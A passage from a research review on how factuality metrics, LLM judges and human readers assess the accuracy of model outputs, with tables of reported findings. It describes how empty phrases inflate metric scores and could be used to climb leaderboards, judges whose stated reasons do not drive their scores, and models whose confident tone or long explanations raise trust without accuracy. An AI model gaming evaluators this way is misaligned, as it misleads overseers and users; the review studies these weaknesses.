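To find difficult cases, Ramprasad and Wallace first trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confidently right and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six metrics did worse on the hard summaries, and QuestEval and SummaC did much worse. Ramprasad and Wallace suggest that the metrics rely on superficial cues. That is plausible, but summaries with incorrect human labels would also tend to end up in the hard group, because the classifier's correct predictions would be counted as wrong. Some of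 the decline could therefore come from the labels.

Their comparison of corrections with harmless edits avoids this problem. They took summaries containing an error and versions that people had corrected, and had GPT-4 write rewordings that kept the meaning. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after a correction. UniEval and MiniCheck often gave lower scores to sentences reworded with negatives, such as "did not realize" in place of "mistakenly believed". Adding a random sentence from the source left the error in place, as padding did in the Marie Curie biography, but for most of the metrics it raised the score about as much as correcting the error, or more.

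Empty phrases had a similar effect. Adding "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary matches the document raised the scores of SummaC and the three trained models by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, but hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores. The increase was about as large as that from a real correction, and often larger than the difference between summaries by large and small language models. In one example, chosen because the change was large, AlignScore's rating of a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76. A developer could use such phrases to move up a leaderboard without correcting any errors.

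The GPT judge has a different weakness. It may score a text against its own background knowledge instead of the source. Suppose someone alters an encyclopedia article to say that Marie Curie moved to London. A summary that says "Paris" is then true but unsupported, and one that says "London" is false but supported. Ramprasad and Wallace tested such pairs and found that the judge scored the unsupported text higher in about 3% of them, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate. The gap between its scores for supported and unsupported texts also narrowed significantly. Ramprasad and Wallace write that GPT models "often" fall back on their own knowledge, which is too strong for an error in 3% of pairs. The weakness would still matter for fiction, or for documents that report a recent change.

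Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested whether factuality scores fall steadily as a text becomes less accurate. They took 100 questions with reference answers from Wikipedia and had a language model write five versions of each answer. The best version paraphrases the reference, and each later version alters more of its facts. For example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changes from July 4, 1776, to August 5, 1776, and then to August 5, 1781. The ideal correlation between the degree of alteration and the score is −1.

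| Method | Correlation with the level of damage | Correlation of the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models, each as a judge | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as a judge | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B splits the claims, an entailment model checks them | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| RAGAS (GPT-4o-mini splits and checks the claims) | −0.87 | −0.95 |

Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that methods that split an answer into claims are more reliable than LLM judges. The two rows for Llama 3.3 support this best, because they use the same language model in both roles. However, the test favours methods that count claims, because the versions differ in how many facts are wrong. The example about the Declaration of Independence answers the question "Who did the United States win its independence from?" The answer is still the British in the first four versions, and only the worst changes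 it to the Spanish. A judge that gave the first four similar scores would be right that they answer the question, but would do badly on the test.

The experiments date from 2025 and used fairly small models as judges. They do not contradict Ramprasad and Wallace's finding that an LLM judge was the hardest metric to manipulate. A metric's score can fall steadily as errors accumulate and still rise when someone adds an empty phrase, so thorough validation must test both harmful and harmless changes.

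### Labels that follow the wrong criterion

Comparing a metric with human labels assumes that both measure the same property. Valjakka and colleagues tested this assumption with the 900 answers they had labelled as factually correct or not. They gave seven LLM judges two prompts, one for checking whether the reference answer supported the answer (factual consistency) and one for checking whether the answer was true (factuality). The table shows the agreement (kappa) between three of the judges and the human labels, separately for answers by Llama, Gemma and Mistral models.

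| Judge | Prompt about support | Prompt about truth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31, 0.24, 0.02 | 0.78, 0.77, 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71, 0.74, 0.69 | 0.76, 0.76, 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37, 0.23, 0.28 | 0.30, 0.47, 0.22 |

When prompted to judge whether the reference supported each answer, GPT-5.4 labelled 144 of the Mistral model's 147 correct answers as hallucinations. The references were only a few words long, so nearly every answer added something they did not contain. When prompted to judge whether each answer was true, GPT-5.4 mislabelled 40, and its agreement with the annotator on the other two models' answers was close to the 0.81 agreement between two people. GPT-5.4 was strictly applying a different criterion under the first prompt, so that result doesn't show that it was a poor judge.

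The prompt about truth was also more detailed, which could have explained the improvement. To check, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a detailed prompt about support and a brief one about truth for another judge, GPT-5-mini. Asking about truth instead of support improved agreement, while adding detail made no measurable difference. In a separate test, the judge flagged 52.9% of correct answers, but only 23.2% after the extra information was removed from the answers.

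Claude Opus 4.7 labelled answers similarly with both prompts, and the study does not establish why. Llama-3-8B went from flagging too many answers to missing real errors, so a better prompt does not always help a weak judge. The reference labels came mainly from one annotator and follow the factual criterion by design. If the annotator had applied the support criterion instead, many of GPT-5.4's errors would have counted as correct. Support could be the better criterion for summaries of a document.

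### Second verdicts after seeing the model's

Human labels can also be plainly wrong. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, *TRUE* re-examined 80 examples that its three best metrics had all misclassified and found annotation errors in 35. This 44% error rate can't be generalized to all the labels, because label errors are concentrated where good metrics disagree with the labels. Still, such errors can cause a very accurate metric to lose points for correct judgments.

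Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, looked for such errors in SummEval and the part of QAGS that covers CNN and Daily Mail articles, two of the summary datasets in *TRUE*. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check each summary, quote any unsupported phrase and give a reason. Two of the researchers then judged cases in which the models and the original label did not all agree, including all 41 in QAGS and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. They could see the original label and both models' reasons.

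When both models contradicted the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of the QAGS cases and 87% of the SummEval cases. Atasoy and colleagues suggest that language models notice subtle errors that the annotators missed. But the adjudicators might also have found the models' reasons persuasive whether or not they were right. The published percentages make it possible to count the cases in each direction, here for both datasets together:

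| Which models contradicted the label | Cases | Adjudicators sided with them |
|---|---|---|
| Both reported an error | 44 | 43 (98%) |
| Only one reported an error | 34 | 29 (85%) |
| Both found no error | 40 | 27 (68%) |
| Only one found no error | 23 | 1 (4%) |

The adjudicators accepted 92% of the models' reports of an error that the label had missed, but only 44% of the models' verdicts that a summary had no error. If they had simply deferred to the models, they should have accepted both kinds of verdict at similar rates. When only one model reported an error, they usually agreed with it over both the label and the other model. They seem to have been swayed more by specific claims of error than by the models themselves.

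A quoted phrase and a reason can help a reader find a mistake that is easy to overlook in a long article. They can also make a harmless simplification look like a mistake, especially since the original label came with no reason. Atasoy and colleagues cannot separate these effects, because nobody judged the same cases without seeing the models' verdicts. A stronger design would give some adjudicators only the article and the summary, and show others a persuasive reason for the opposite verdict. If the second group changed its mind as readily as the adjudicators in the original study did, the reasons would be swaying adjudicators as well as revealing errors.

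Two features of the procedure also favour the models. When the adjudicators could not agree, a majority of five votes decided the label, and two of those votes came from the models. The adjudicators also re-examined only disputed cases, so they could not find errors shared by the label and both models. Agreement among all three could therefore only rise or stay the same, and on QAGS it rose from 82.6% to 88.9%. Gemini's measured accuracy on QAGS rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, but some of that increase may come from the procedure itself. Checking a random sample of undisputed cases as well would give a fairer estimate.

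### Whether a judge's reasons produce its score

The reasons an LLM judge gives are also explanations, so they can be unfaithful. In *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) tested three open models that list the errors in a text before scoring it from 1 to 5. For each error, the judge quotes a phrase, explains the problem and rates its severity. The researchers altered this list and had the judge produce the score again, much as Lanham and colleagues altered chains of thought.

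In an experiment with one judge that rated the factual consistency of summaries, deleting all but one of the listed errors changed the score in only 32% to 37% of cases. Across all the judges and datasets, making every error two points more severe changed between 21% and 68% of scores. Adding an error described as one that "completely compromises the quality of this text" changed the factual consistency score of the QAGS summaries in 24% to 51% of cases, depending on the judge. Deleting errors lowered the score, usually in 1% to 3% of cases. Overall, the judges responded more to how serious an explanation sounded than to its severity number.

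These results leave some room for doubt. The judge can still read the original text, so it may notice a deleted error again or recognise that an invented one is not there, and then it would be sensible to keep the same score. A score already at the bottom of the scale also cannot fall. But if an accurate list had little influence on the score, it would still mislead a developer who expected the score to rise after correcting everything on it.

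The adjudicators in Atasoy and colleagues' study could use a model's reasons even if those reasons had not produced its verdict, because they could check in the article whether a quoted phrase was supported. Terentowicz and colleagues point to TIGERScore for readers who want to know why a text got a particular score, but they report that its scores correlate less well with human ratings. This metric adds up the penalties for the listed errors instead of having a model choose the total, so the list determines the score by design.

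## Whether people's confidence tracks the accuracy of answers

Most people who ask a model a question see only its answer and any explanation that comes with it, whereas annotators who label factuality datasets can check each statement against a source. Perceived accuracy is a person's estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. It is easier to test than perceived faithfulness because researchers can find out which answers were right.

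### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers someone is 80% sure of are right. It discriminates well if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The figures below are invented:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
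| Model's confidence | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Reader's confidence | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|)

The model was 80% confident in five answers, of which four were right, and 40% confident in five, of which two were right. Its calibration error is therefore zero. The reader was 90% confident in five answers and 80% confident in the other five, but only three in each group were right. The reader's error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25.

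AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. There are 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The model was more confident in the right answer in 12 pairs, less confident in two and equally confident in ten. If each tie counts as half, the model's AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 0.71. The reader's is 0.5, no better than guessing.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) calls these differences between model and reader the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. Here they are 0.25 and 0.21. Closing one gap doesn't necessarily close the other. If the reader lowered every estimate by 25 points, the calibration error would fall to 0.05 but the AUROC would stay at 0.5. A general warning that AI makes mistakes could have this effect, making readers more cautious without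 helping them find the four wrong answers.

### Estimating accuracy from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues measured both gaps with 301 people. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Some participants read the explanations the models wrote by default, while others read versions that varied in length and stated confidence. The last column below is an estimate of how people would do if the wording matched the model's confidence.

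| Measure and model | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUROC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUROC, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

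With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. The calibration gap was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which answered difficult multiple-choice questions, but only 0.024 for GPT-4o mini, which answered trivia questions.

The choice of questions may have widened the calibration gap. The researchers selected questions from across the range of model confidence, so the experiment included more low-confidence answers than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger trivia set correctly, but only 63% of the experiment's questions. A participant who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. The selection matters less for discrimination, because a general opinion of a model does not help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

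People were most confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), less confident with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". However, their confidence did not separate correct from incorrect answers any better with the long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with the bare statements (0.57). Both scores are low partly because the experiment varied the stated confidence regardless of how confident the model was.

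People may be better at spotting errors in medium-length answers than in short or long ones. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people rejected an estimated 54% of wrong answers of medium length, compared with 25% of short ones and 31% of long ones. Short answers may give readers too little to check, and mistakes may be harder to notice in long ones.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

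In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, stated confidence strongly affected people's estimates, which were lowest when an explanation began "I am not sure", higher for "somewhat sure" and highest for "sure". To estimate the effect of accurate wording, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. This reduced both gaps for all three models.

Nobody in this experiment used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give the best results on the same ratings, which makes the improvement look larger. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203, still better than with default explanations.

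In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Matched wording improved their estimates but did not make their own answers more accurate, probably because most lacked the specialist knowledge to correct the model. Outside an experiment, someone who knows that an answer is doubtful could look it up.

Wording that matches a model's confidence is also only as informative as that confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, which compares a model's repeated answers. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, withholding enough doubtful answers to reduce the error rate from 25% to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct answers.

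Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, and they were more overconfident on harder questions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that all eight tested models were overconfident on the MMMU-Pro benchmark, by 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated on another benchmark, and by as much as 59.6 points for other models. Higher stated confidence still generally went with higher accuracy, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. How much a reader could learn from an accurate report of a model's confidence therefore depends on the model and on how researchers obtain the figure.

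The confident tone that models use by default is weak evidence that an answer is right. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), earlier studies found that models seldom use hedges such as "possibly", and that their stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94% regardless of quality.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use a model's answers when answering questions themselves. Each of 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from Theta, an invented AI system that was right half the time. Theta's responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Participants also rated their confidence in their own final answers from 1 to 7.

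| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence when it was right | Confidence when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Without sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, and were more confident after reading a wrong one. This reflects the choice of questions. The researchers used only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, and the wrong answer often seemed more natural.

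Explanations increased agreement by 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones, but the difference between these increases was not significant. One-sided arguments had a similar effect in Palod and colleagues' study of false trust. Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT justify both the right and the wrong answer to each question. Without sources, participants rated the quality of the justifications almost the same, at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

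Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. The effect was modest, partly because participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants reached the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they didn't, and 19.5% if there were no sources. Even those who opened a source accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers. People who chose to open links may also have been more careful in other ways, so reading the sources may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

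The links in this experiment were real and relevant, and their content tended to be accurate. Citations can also influence readers just by being present. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated answers with one or five citations as more trustworthy than answers with none, but five citations did not raise trust more than one did. Random citations reduced trust, so at least some readers noticed when a citation did not fit the answer.

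People were also more sceptical when an explanation contradicted itself. In one response, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so Brazil's share is about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally, in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so differences between the questions could account for some of the effect.

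### Evidence next to the verdict

People open evidence much more often when it is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict of true or false, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents that opened with a click. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants could use the verdict or decide that it needed more research. One group received an explanation of the verdict, another received an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a control group received only a restatement of the verdict and percentage.

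| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Participants who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

All three groups distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and the explanations made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. People who received explanations read less of the evidence, possibly because the explanations quoted its important parts. For example, the explanation for the windmill claim quoted a passage saying that a turbine on a good site could repay the energy used to build it in three years or less.

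Warren and colleagues conclude that evidence is central to how people judge an AI system. Participants reported using it in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other information. But every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much it improved their judgement. Warren and colleagues' participants were much less likely to use a wrong verdict than Kim and colleagues' participants were to agree with a wrong answer, but the former could also ask for more research.

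The certainty percentage had a large effect on whether participants used a verdict. They used 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be right. A certainty percentage can therefore mislead readers in the same way as confident wording.

### Tone and unnoticed errors

In Park and colleagues' study, confident wording made participants less likely to report errors in reasoning about moral judgements, but tone hardly affected their trust in the system. But in Steyvers and colleagues' study, the phrase "I am not sure" clearly lowered participants' confidence. The studies' designs may explain this difference. Steyvers and colleagues used phrases that referred directly to the answer, and each participant could compare many responses. Park and colleagues changed words within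 the reasoning, such as "might" or "definitely", and showed each participant only one text.

Among the participants who read flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99 out of 7. Those who missed the flaw gave it 3.12, close to the average of 3.23 for sound reasoning. However, some participants may have reported an error because they already distrusted the system or disagreed with its verdict. Participants were generally more likely to report an error when the verdict conflicted with the benchmark's label, even if the reasoning was sound.

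### Which cues are informative

| Cue | Effect on people | Information about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer explanations raise confidence | No benefit for discrimination in Steyvers and colleagues' study |
| Confident tone | Raises confidence or hides errors | Useful only if it matches a confidence that tracks accuracy |
| Presence of citations | Raises trust | Depends on whether the sources are real and relevant |
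| Content of sources | Helps people reject wrong answers | Strong if the sources are reliable, but many people don't read them |
| Contradictions | Reduce agreement with wrong answers | A good warning sign, but many wrong answers have none |

None of these experiments varied fluency separately. Fluency is unlikely to be a good indicator of accuracy, because models write fluently whether or not they are right. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

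### User ratings as a measure of factuality

Because people respond to uninformative cues, a system can get higher confidence ratings without being more accurate. Suppose readers' confidence averages 72% for right answers and 66% for wrong ones, and that system A is right 80% of the time and system B 70%. If nothing else affected the ratings, A would average 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 66 = 70.8 and B would average 70.2, so a ten-point difference in accuracy would change the average rating by only 0.6 points. If B writes longer explanations that raise each of its ratings by two points, its average will be 72.2, higher than A's.

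As with ratings of faithfulness, adding raters would not remove a bias that most of them share. Training on such ratings could make the problem worse, because people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, as Steyvers and colleagues point out.

User ratings directly measure perceived accuracy, which developers need to know to find out whether people trust a system too much. To measure factuality, developers should give raters reliable evidence and ask them to check each statement against it, as trained annotators do.
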